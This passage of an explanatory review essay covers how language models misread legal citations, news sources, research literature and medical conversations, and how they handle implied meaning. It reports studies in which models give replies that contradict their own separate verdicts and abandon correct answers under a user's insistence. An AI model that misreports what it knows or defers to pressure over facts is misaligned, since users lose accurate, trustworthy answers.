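Looking up a citation catches a nonexistent case, and software can do this with almost no human judgment. But a lookup doesn't catch a real case that has been misdescribed. The fake Varghese opinion, for example, cites Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch, a real 1968 Supreme Court decision, with the correct name, volume and page. Varghese was supposed to be about the bankruptcy stay, which automatically halts lawsuits against a company that files for bankruptcy. Kaiser Steel involves a different kind of stay. The Supreme Court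 held that a federal court should have put its own case on hold while the New Mexico courts settled a question about their state's constitution. The decision doesn't address whether an airline's bankruptcy extends a passenger's deadline. To notice this, a reader has to know what Mata needed to prove and see that "stay" means something different in the two opinions.

The Varghese text attributes In re PPI Enterprises to the Second Circuit, but the Third Circuit decided it. Mata's case was before a federal trial court in New York, which has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions but not the Third's. The PPI decision did not discuss the bankruptcy stay, but the wrong attribution would have mattered even if it had.

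A citation to a real case can also be wrong because of the case's date or later history. ChatGPT credited El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng with a passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but the Supreme Court decided that case in January 1999 and countries did not sign the treaty until May. A decision can also lose its legal force while its citation stays the same. Castel mentions a lawyer whom a judge admonished in 1993 for failing to disclose that an appeals court had vacated the only decision he relied on for an argument. Software can help because legal databases flag many such reversals, but someone still has to work out whether the reversal affects the part of the decision that matters.

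Court rules are starting to require verification. UNC Law Library quotes a new state rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Kaiser Steel citation would meet the first condition, and also the second if "accurately cited" means only that the name and numbers are right.

No one seems to have published how often current court filings misdescribe real cases. Charlotin's list probably understates these errors relative to fake cases, because an opponent can discover a fake in a minute but has to read a real decision to find that it is irrelevant. The nearest recent evidence is from science, where *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) finds that current models overstate what real papers establish. The researchers used AI models to assess both the answers and the cited papers, so those models may share some of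 the weaknesses being measured.

Models can also detect some of these errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) presents a dataset of scientific citations that misrepresent their sources, which the researchers used to test models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. When the models only had to decide whether a citation was right or wrong, the F1 score was above 89%, which requires finding most of the wrong citations and raising few false alarms. However, annotators created the wrong citations by distorting correct ones, mostly from machine learning papers, and naturally occurring errors may be harder to spot. A legal version would also need to include the jurisdiction, the case's later history and what the lawyer is trying to prove.

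## News answers: misreading a source that is supplied

In May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, who the pope was. Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis, and then that he had died on 21 April 2025. It cited the same Wikipedia page for both statements. Checking only that the page existed would not have exposed the error, because Copilot had misreported a real source, as chatbots have also done with genuine court decisions.

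The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published this answer in their joint study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). All the assistants they tested could search the web, so missing knowledge only partly explains their errors.

### How retrieval loses context

When an assistant searches the web, its software turns the user's question into a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software then copies passages from some of those pages into the context window. Finally, the model writes an answer from the question and the passages, and usually adds links.

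Context can be lost at any of these steps. The query may leave out the date or the user's country. The search engine may return a page on the right topic that answers a different question. Someone reading a newspaper sees the date, the byline and whether the piece is a report or a humour column, but a passage copied from a web page may include none of these. Even if the passage includes them, the model may fail to use them.

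The best-known failure came in May 2024, just after Google added automatic summaries called AI Overviews to its search results in the United States. One summary suggested that people whose cheese slid off their pizza mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The idea came from a joke posted on the forum Reddit eleven years earlier. The search had found a post on the right topic, but the summary repeated the joke as serious advice.

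The EBU study contains similar cases from news.

| What went missing | The assistant's answer | Its source |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Copilot: a bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | A BBC article from 2006 |
| The genre | Gemini: Elon Musk allegedly gave a Nazi salute, with a lewd joke quoted in support | A satirical segment on Radio France |
| The fact that it was an opinion | Copilot: NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history | An interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra |
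| The speaker | ChatGPT: Volodymyr Zelensky called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair" | An article that attributes the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko |

The broadcasters saved the answers and the links, but they could not see which passages the software had put in ChatGPT's context window. ChatGPT may have received an excerpt without the minister's name, or it may have received the name and failed to use it.

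### What the journalists counted

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They based the questions on real searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own coverage where possible. Every question started a new chat, so the study did not test how the assistants handle information spread over several turns. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria had similar thresholds.

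| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Missing context | Opinion presented as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 6% |

Overall, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, but only 18% did when Gemini was excluded. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to any of the broadcaster's articles. The assistants differed much less in accuracy, and each had significant problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations.

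To check for missing context, the journalists asked whether an answer gave a non-expert reader enough information, and enough of the relevant viewpoints, to understand the issue. For example, one ChatGPT answer stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is about 11%. But the researchers who produced the figure had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

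The 14% figure for missing context does not estimate how often assistants misread a situation. The journalists considered what a typical reader would need, not what the particular person asking needed. They also recorded many losses of context under other headings, such as outdated answers about the pope under accuracy and the use of satire under sourcing. Answer length matters too, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot did worst on context because it wrote the shortest answers.

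Leaving sourcing aside, the share of answers with significant issues varied widely by question. It was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 47% for "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The earthquake question has a number for an answer, but it still requires interpretation, because a model has to work out which of many reports is the latest and which figures are counts. Perplexity described a range of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths as unconfirmed, but didn't explain that it was a forecast from just after the earthquake. The US Geological Survey's model had given that range a 35% probability.

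Current products probably have lower rates than these. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Missing context fell from 22% to 13%, and opinion presented as fact from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough because the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, and the first included some paid versions. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

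A newer test had encouraging results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results, the same kind of product that produced the glue recommendation, did worse.

### Answers that change from day to day

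Each broadcaster in the EBU study asked each assistant a question only once per language, so the study could not show whether the answer would change the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first 22 questions, which range from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. The charity's staff scored the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

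Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. An answer can change overnight because the model draws its tokens at random, the search engine returns different pages, or the company has updated the product. A consistent answer can also be wrong, as when a model gives last year's benefit rate every day.

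In the report, models repeatedly gave outdated information and failed to allow for differences between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several gave a rule that holds in one part of the UK as if it held everywhere. Such an answer is context-stripped, because it may be correct for one reader and wrong for another who typed the same question. The assistant could have asked where the user lived, or listed the differences.

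Sometimes the source is out of date. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website wrongly gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers in catered accommodation. A model that read the page correctly would still have misinformed its user. The existence of a correct page is not enough either. Full Fact reported in August 2026 that chatbots had repeated misinformation both before and after it published fact checks on the same claims.

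### Search and editorial standards

These studies measure more than how well an assistant reads its sources. It can get a poor mark because its search failed, or because a journalist applied a professional standard that has little to do with understanding.

There is good evidence that chatbots often get news questions wrong because their searches miss the right article. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting (*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI, 2026). The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% followed searches that found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the model answered from a page on the same topic that contained different facts. When a model found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

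Accuracy on stories from the BBC's Hindi service was 79.3%, nearly ten percentage points below the next-lowest service, although the models read Hindi fluently. One Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A model found an English-language page that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

This is good evidence that models can extract a detail from an article, but most of the questions asked for figures, names, times and places, which a model can find without recognising a joke or an opinion. The format also helped, since accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions about US and Canadian news, but between 19% and 70% after Suzgun and Zou made one detail in each question false, for instance by attributing something to the wrong person. Gemini 3 Pro flagged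 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of these questions correctly.

The complaint about editorial standards applies mainly to the EBU study. Its journalists checked how assistants treated their own employers' work, and they marked down anything that might make a broadcaster look partial. NOS objected that ChatGPT made a value judgment by calling some climate measures "positive". The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, probably partly because graders differed. The instruction to use a broadcaster's coverage may have encouraged Gemini to credit broadcasters without linking to them.

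News organisations have good reasons to apply their own standards. In the Columbia Journalism Review article *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar argue that AI companies' tests rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, such as transparency and objectivity. But applying newsroom standards means that the 45% figure measures how far assistants fall short of public-service journalism, so we can't treat it as a rate of misunderstanding.

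Search and house style do not easily explain some of the EBU's examples. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited makes clear that the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for not doing enough against fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the site of the Georgian broadcaster 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Overall, 15% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy. To find out how much of this is misreading, researchers need to control the text the model is given.

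### When the text contradicts what the model learned

An assistant often has to choose between the answer its training favours and the answer in a retrieved passage, and it can err in either direction. In May 2025 Gemini described Donald Trump's return to office as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. It seems to have relied on older information from its training. In the pizza glue case, the model followed the retrieved text despite whatever it had learned about eating glue.

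Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this choice in more than ten million trials on twelve models, covering arithmetic, logic and several sciences. They measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer on its own, then supplied an answer from a source such as a tool or a user and recorded whether the model adopted it. In separate trials, they asked the model whether the supplied answer was correct. In their opening example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127.

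They describe the outcome with a simple law. If we compare the supplied answer with the model's own, then

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × strength of the evidence

The exponent w is the weight the model gives to its initial view. An ideal reasoner, who updates by Bayes' rule, has a w of 1. In the arithmetic trials, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave up their initial view too easily.

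Suppose a model initially assigns 127 ten times the probability of 137, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 by five. If the initial odds have a weight of 1, 127 is still twice as likely as 137 after the report. If they have a weight of 0.4, the initial ratio shrinks from ten to about 2.5, and the report then makes 137 about twice as likely as 127. The initial odds still have some influence at this lower weight. If 127 had started out a thousand times as likely as 137, it would still be about three times as likely after the same report.

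A model is most likely to accept a wrong answer when it matches a mistake the model was already likely to make. The same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model starts with more correct answers that the evidence can change to wrong ones.

Models also adopted answers that they had correctly rejected in the separate trials. They did so 93% to 100% of the time in logic problems and up to 99.4% of the time in some science problems. Kawada and Kellis could read a signal of the verdict inside a Llama model, but changing that signal barely affected the model's answer. In a Gemma model, changing the corresponding signal did affect the answer. The Llama result resembles the work on unfamiliar names, where internal activity could reveal that an entity was fake without controlling what the model wrote.

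It is less clear how far this explains errors about the news. The experiments supplied short proposed answers, while a news article has a date, a publisher and an argument, which give a reader reasons to trust or doubt it. The law does suggest why a new pope would be a hard case. A model trained before his election would give his name a very low initial probability, so the article would have to be strong evidence to overcome it. Researchers could test this by giving models articles that differ only in the name or the date.

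### Research questions that sound already answered

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Guy Zyskind tested models on something closer to a real reading task. He took 40 research questions from papers accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new, so the questions had presumably been open until then. For each question, the model searched the earlier literature, excluding the paper that answered it, and wrote an ordinary reply to a researcher who asked whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, the model received the same earlier papers and had to answer yes or no.

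In the yes-or-no test, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary replies made this clear. All six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had a gap of this kind, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Most of the unclear replies hedged. One began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open."

Different search results cannot explain the gap. When Zyskind gave every system the same papers, the systems judged 92% of the questions to be open but stated this plainly in only 52% of ordinary replies. They did much better when the supplied papers did answer a question, acknowledging it in 88% to 100% of replies.

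A closely related paper caused much of the hedging. Zyskind made a set of questions by altering published ones, then replaced the closest paper with another on the same general topic. The share of hedged replies fell from 61% to 33%, although the models rated almost all the questions as open with either paper. Memory interfered here too, since removing the closest paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the model did not remember it from training, but by only 14 points if it did.

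Whether a hedge is an error is debatable. A careful colleague might also reply that most of the work has been done, and the two AI models that labelled the replies had to decide which were cautious and which were vague. Claims about what a paper did are easier to judge. In their replies to the 40 conference questions, the models claimed 43 times that a paper answered the question completely or in all but one important part, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the same models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34. On the constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

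The models could therefore usually tell what a paper had established, but often did not use this in their replies. Across 22 models that read identical papers, more capable models tended to judge more accurately (a correlation of 0.65) but also to have larger gaps between judgment and reply (0.81). Telling a model to state its verdict first raised the share of clear replies only from 52% to 63%, because its later description of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind raised the share to 92% by assembling the reply from the model's verdict and its checks of the papers, each obtained separately.

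## Medical advice: the same knowledge in conversation

A model that judges a research question correctly when asked for a verdict often fails to use that judgment in an ordinary reply. Medical advice has a similar gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models full written descriptions of patients, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who discussed the same cases with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%.

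The Oxford-led study was a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student developing a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants each played the patient in one or two scenarios. Three groups each had help from one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

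| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Relevant condition came up in conversation | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. Participants' lack of medical training can't fully explain this, because the control group had no more training.

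### Where the conversations failed

The cinema scenario describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, includes two of the conversations about it. One participant told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, their neck was too stiff to look down, and light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. Another participant described the same symptoms but added that this was their worst headache ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

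Both participants had read that the headache was sudden, but the first left this out, perhaps without realising that it mattered. GPT-4o gave a context-stripped answer, with advice that suits most people with a headache and sore eyes. It could have obtained the missing fact by asking how the headache began.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The Star calls this user error, but doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. They take a history, which is often enough for a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed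 with the final one in 66 cases.

Missing information also accounts for less than half of the loss. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, so about 26 of the 60 percentage points were lost by then. At least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Participants did pass over correct suggestions, but the models made this easy by mentioning an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were on the doctors' list. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking correct conditions from the model's suggestions.

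Other errors come entirely from the models. Even when given the full scenario, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Much of their difficulty in judging urgency therefore has nothing to do with conversation. In one exchange, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although every participant lived in the UK.

### Whether newer systems do better

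Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are much better at health questions. No one appears to have repeated the randomised experiment with newer models, so the evidence about them comes from tests that differ from that experiment in important ways.

Some of these tests leave out the conversation. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 case descriptions and found no overall improvement in newer models. The best, o1-mini, gave the right advice 74% of the time. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models' answers to patients' questions about respiratory problems. GPT-5.5 gave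 the best answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

In one structured test, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, made the same kind of error in 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI objected that the product is designed for people to add context through follow-up questions, according to Advisory Board (2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports the objection. It compared the test's rigid format with messages written as a patient would write them, and found that the format affects how models behave. But it rejects the simple conclusion that natural conversation fixes the problem.

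The closest newer equivalent of the Oxford comparison uses simulated patients. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records and tested 15 models on each case in two ways. In one, the model received the whole record. In the other, it played the doctor and had up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient, a second language model that answered from the record. Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points in conversation. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64% to 25%. The best result in conversation was 42%, from Kimi-K2.5.

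These patients answered every question as truthfully as the record allowed, and the model made the diagnosis itself, so nobody could ignore its advice. The drop therefore comes mostly from how the models gathered and used information. Their questions were nearly always relevant but uncovered only 10% to 37% of the record, and most models usually stopped before using all their turns.

Simulated patients are a poor guide to how real people will do, though. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Their scores in the different scenarios were also unrelated to how well real people named conditions.

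*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the next ones, while GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 was better throughout, but its score fell twice as far, although later questions may be harder. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, and corrected or added to at most six. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and taking a history for a doctor is easier than advising a patient without one. Newer models give better answers to many medical questions, but there is no good evidence yet that the gap between the medical knowledge in these models and what people get from them has narrowed.

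### The same task in pieces

People reveal different information in real conversations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of conversation itself. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same information either all at once or one piece at a time.

In one of their problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. If a model answers before the message about melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

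The researchers divided 600 instructions in this way, across six tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, with another language model simulating the user. Scores were 39% lower on average, in relative terms, when the instructions arrived in pieces. Every model did worse on every task. The divided version gave the models one advantage, because they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

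To find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent, Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For example, a model that scored between 71 and 95 when given the whole instruction might score between 29 and 80 when given it in pieces. The models could therefore still do most of the tasks in conversation, but whether they succeeded depended far more on chance.

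Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, and a program can check the code and database queries by running them. Models did worse on these tasks too. Having a checkable answer doesn't prevent mistakes if the model starts work before it has the full specification and cannot run the check itself.

### How early assumptions persist

Laban and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to premature answers. The model fills the gaps in an incomplete request with assumptions and proposes a full solution. It then bases its next reply on that solution as well as on what the user said. When the user adds a fact, the model tends to patch its earlier attempt instead of starting again. Longer replies contain more assumptions, which may be why the two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The models also gave too little weight to information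 from the middle of the conversation.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing how the user repeats information. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces, all in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
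| One piece per message, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Splitting the instruction into pieces did little harm when all the pieces were in one message, so awkward wording does not explain the losses. Restating everything at the end helped, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start. By then it had all the information in one place, so the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining loss.

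Making the models choose their words less randomly helped little, and the loss appeared even with only two turns. But there was no loss when the researchers gave the models a document to translate in pieces, because a model can translate two sentences and move on. The loss occurs when a later piece changes what the whole answer should be, as the detail about the melting snowballs does.

Later studies found the same problem in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that can retrieve documents. Some did worse as soon as the question was put as a conversation, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users revise their requests, and found relative performance losses of up to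 about 30%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had more trouble as the changes became more complex. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six mostly older models revised programs over eight turns, and in 40% to 73% of the tasks they broke some behaviour that had been correct.

The loss may be smaller in the newest models. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. According to the paper, its automatic judge could not see some of the evidence from earlier turns, so even this difference may not be caused by the conversation. Its follow-ups are also separate requests rather than pieces of one request, so the result is hard to compare with the 39% loss in 2025.

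### False statements that outlast a correction

A user can also introduce a falsehood and later withdraw it. In medicine, the falsehood might be a relative's confident remark that a headache is only a migraine. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier work in which reassurance from family or friends led models to give less urgent advice.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether a model returns to its original answer after the user retracts a false claim. In one example, the user asks whether toads are frogs. The model correctly answers yes, but changes its answer after the user insists that toads and frogs are different species. When the user then asks the model to ignore that claim and answer from factual knowledge, it repeats the false answer.

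Shnaidman tested seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two collections. He measured the probability each model assigned to the user's false answer in a clean conversation, under pressure, and after the request to ignore it. For Mistral-7B on the harder collection, the averages were 9%, 92% and 75%. Qwen2.5-14B recovered much better on the other collection, which covers common misconceptions, with averages of 8%, 93% and 11%.

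Seven models and two collections make 14 combinations. The next table shows how many returned to normal after different repairs.

| Repair | Combinations that recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user says the earlier claim was wrong | 2 |
| The model is told to verify its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the factual question replaces the conversation | 12 |
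| The conversation is deleted | 14 |

The criterion for recovery was so strict that a retraction could help considerably and still count as a failure. Accuracy, for instance, had to return to within one percentage point of its original level. Deletion was bound to do well because it leaves the model with almost the same prompt as the clean conversation. The results for summaries are more useful because they suggest that software could remove the pressure from a conversation while keeping its substance.

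Simply mentioning the false answer had a weaker effect than a user's insistence on it, and long neutral conversations had almost no effect. But the conversation history also contained the model's own false answers, so the experiment can't separate deference to the user from consistency with what the model has already written, the mechanism Laban and colleagues describe. The tested models are also small, and Shnaidman notes that commercial systems may behave differently.

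Good evidence can overcome the false claim even when the whole conversation is kept. When Shnaidman added a trusted statement based on the answer key, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. A real assistant has no answer key, so this is an upper limit on what a search for evidence could achieve. The assistant also has to recognise when the user's correction is what it should trust.

### Whether models can learn to ask

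A model could avoid many of these errors by asking a question at the right moment instead of making an assumption. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training works against this, because learning to continue a text doesn't teach a model to detect what is missing. Tests that give no credit for asking questions make the problem worse.

The argument identifies a real weakness, but probably not a permanent one. When asked, Claude 3.5 Haiku could already suggest a further symptom to check for in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. The difficulty is getting a model to ask follow-up questions unprompted. According to The Star, OpenAI says that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask one as the version in the Oxford study, though many replies could still lack one if the starting rate was low. Users seem to welcome such questions. *Towards Better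 Health Conversations* (2025), a Google study, found that they preferred an assistant designed to seek context to an ordinary one.

Newer models may also be better at recognising when they can't decide. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models classify reports of patient safety incidents, including ambiguous ones that they should escalate to a person. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally accurate overall, but GPT-5 almost never escalated the ambiguous cases, while GPT-5.5 escalated them much more often. This shows that accuracy on clear cases is a poor guide to how a model handles unclear ones, though we can't tell from these results which change in training made the difference.

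Teaching a model which question to ask is harder. In Mohamed and colleagues' simulated consultations, questions became more relevant with more turns, but diagnostic accuracy levelled off after six to twelve turns. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, uncovered 37% of the record and diagnosed 36% of cases correctly, while Kimi-K2.5 uncovered only 14% and diagnosed 42% correctly. Rewarding a model for asking more questions would therefore be a crude remedy. Developers would need to reward questions whose answers change the advice, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

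## Implied meaning, belief and politeness

If a patient doesn't mention that a headache came on suddenly, the model lacks information it needs. Sometimes, though, a speaker gives the listener all the necessary information but leaves the main point unsaid. Suppose one burglar asks another, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies, "I wore gloves." The reply means "no", although its literal meaning is only about gloves.

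The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unspoken meaning an implicature. He explained that people in conversation assume they are cooperating. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more, avoids false or unfounded claims, stays relevant and is clear. Grice called these the maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. If a reply seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. A remark about gloves would be relevant to the burglar's question only if the gloves had prevented fingerprints.

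In an example from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did at a talent show. If she replies "Alex sang a song", she has told you less than you wanted to know, and you would probably infer that the performance was dull. If she replies "Danny's performance was excellent", she has changed the subject, which suggests that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's. These implied meanings, called implicatures, don't follow logically from what the speaker says, so she can cancel them. Betsy could say "Alex sang a song, and it was wonderful" without contradicting herself.

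### Working out "not all" from "some"

The Rational Speech Acts model expresses Grice's reasoning in probabilities. Suppose a teacher says that some of the students passed an exam. This is literally true even if they all passed, but most listeners would conclude that not all of them did. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the listener initially considers "all" and "some but not all" equally likely, and that the teacher can only say "some" or "all".

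A literal listener considers only whether the sentence is true. "Some" is true in both cases, so a listener who hears it still gives each case a probability of 50%. "All" is true in only one case, so a listener who hears it is certain which case is true.

The speaker, here the teacher, predicts how this listener would interpret each word. The teacher's chance of saying a word is proportional to the probability that the listener would give the truth after hearing it. If only some students passed, the listener would give that a probability of 50% after hearing "some" and 0% after hearing "all", so the teacher always says "some". If every student passed, the listener would give that a probability of 50% after hearing "some" and 100% after hearing "all", so the teacher says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time.

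A listener who reasons about the speaker asks which case better explains the choice of "some". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "some but not all" is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = ¾

so this listener reaches 75%. A speaker with a stronger preference for the informative word would make the inference stronger. If the speaker squares the literal listener's probabilities before choosing, the result is 83%.

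The inference also depends on what the listener already expected. If the listener was 90% sure that everyone would pass, the original calculation raises the probability of "some but not all" only from 10% to 19%. The model assumes that the teacher knows all the results, but a teacher who had marked only half the papers might say "some" because she didn't know about the rest.

This simple version cannot explain irony, because the literal listener gives no probability to a meaning that contradicts the words. *(RSA)²* (2025) extends the model to account for the speaker's rhetorical strategy. Combining it with language models partly reduced their bias towards reading ironic remarks literally.

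A listener can also reach the right answer without any of this reasoning. Someone who has often heard "some" used to mean "not all" could have learned the association, so a high score on a test of implicature is hard to interpret.

### Where models match people

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 exchanges like the one about fingerprints, in which an indirect reply means yes or no. People were right 86.2% of the time on average. Without worked examples, models with only pretraining scored between 51% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, which the researchers added later, scored about 82%, and matched people when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Models trained on varied instructions did much better than the others, so post-training seems to have made a large difference.

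Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, used 718 exchanges from the same collection. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8% of the English ones right, about the same as people in the earlier study, although the researchers had minimised its reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another 2026 model, got only 65.8%.

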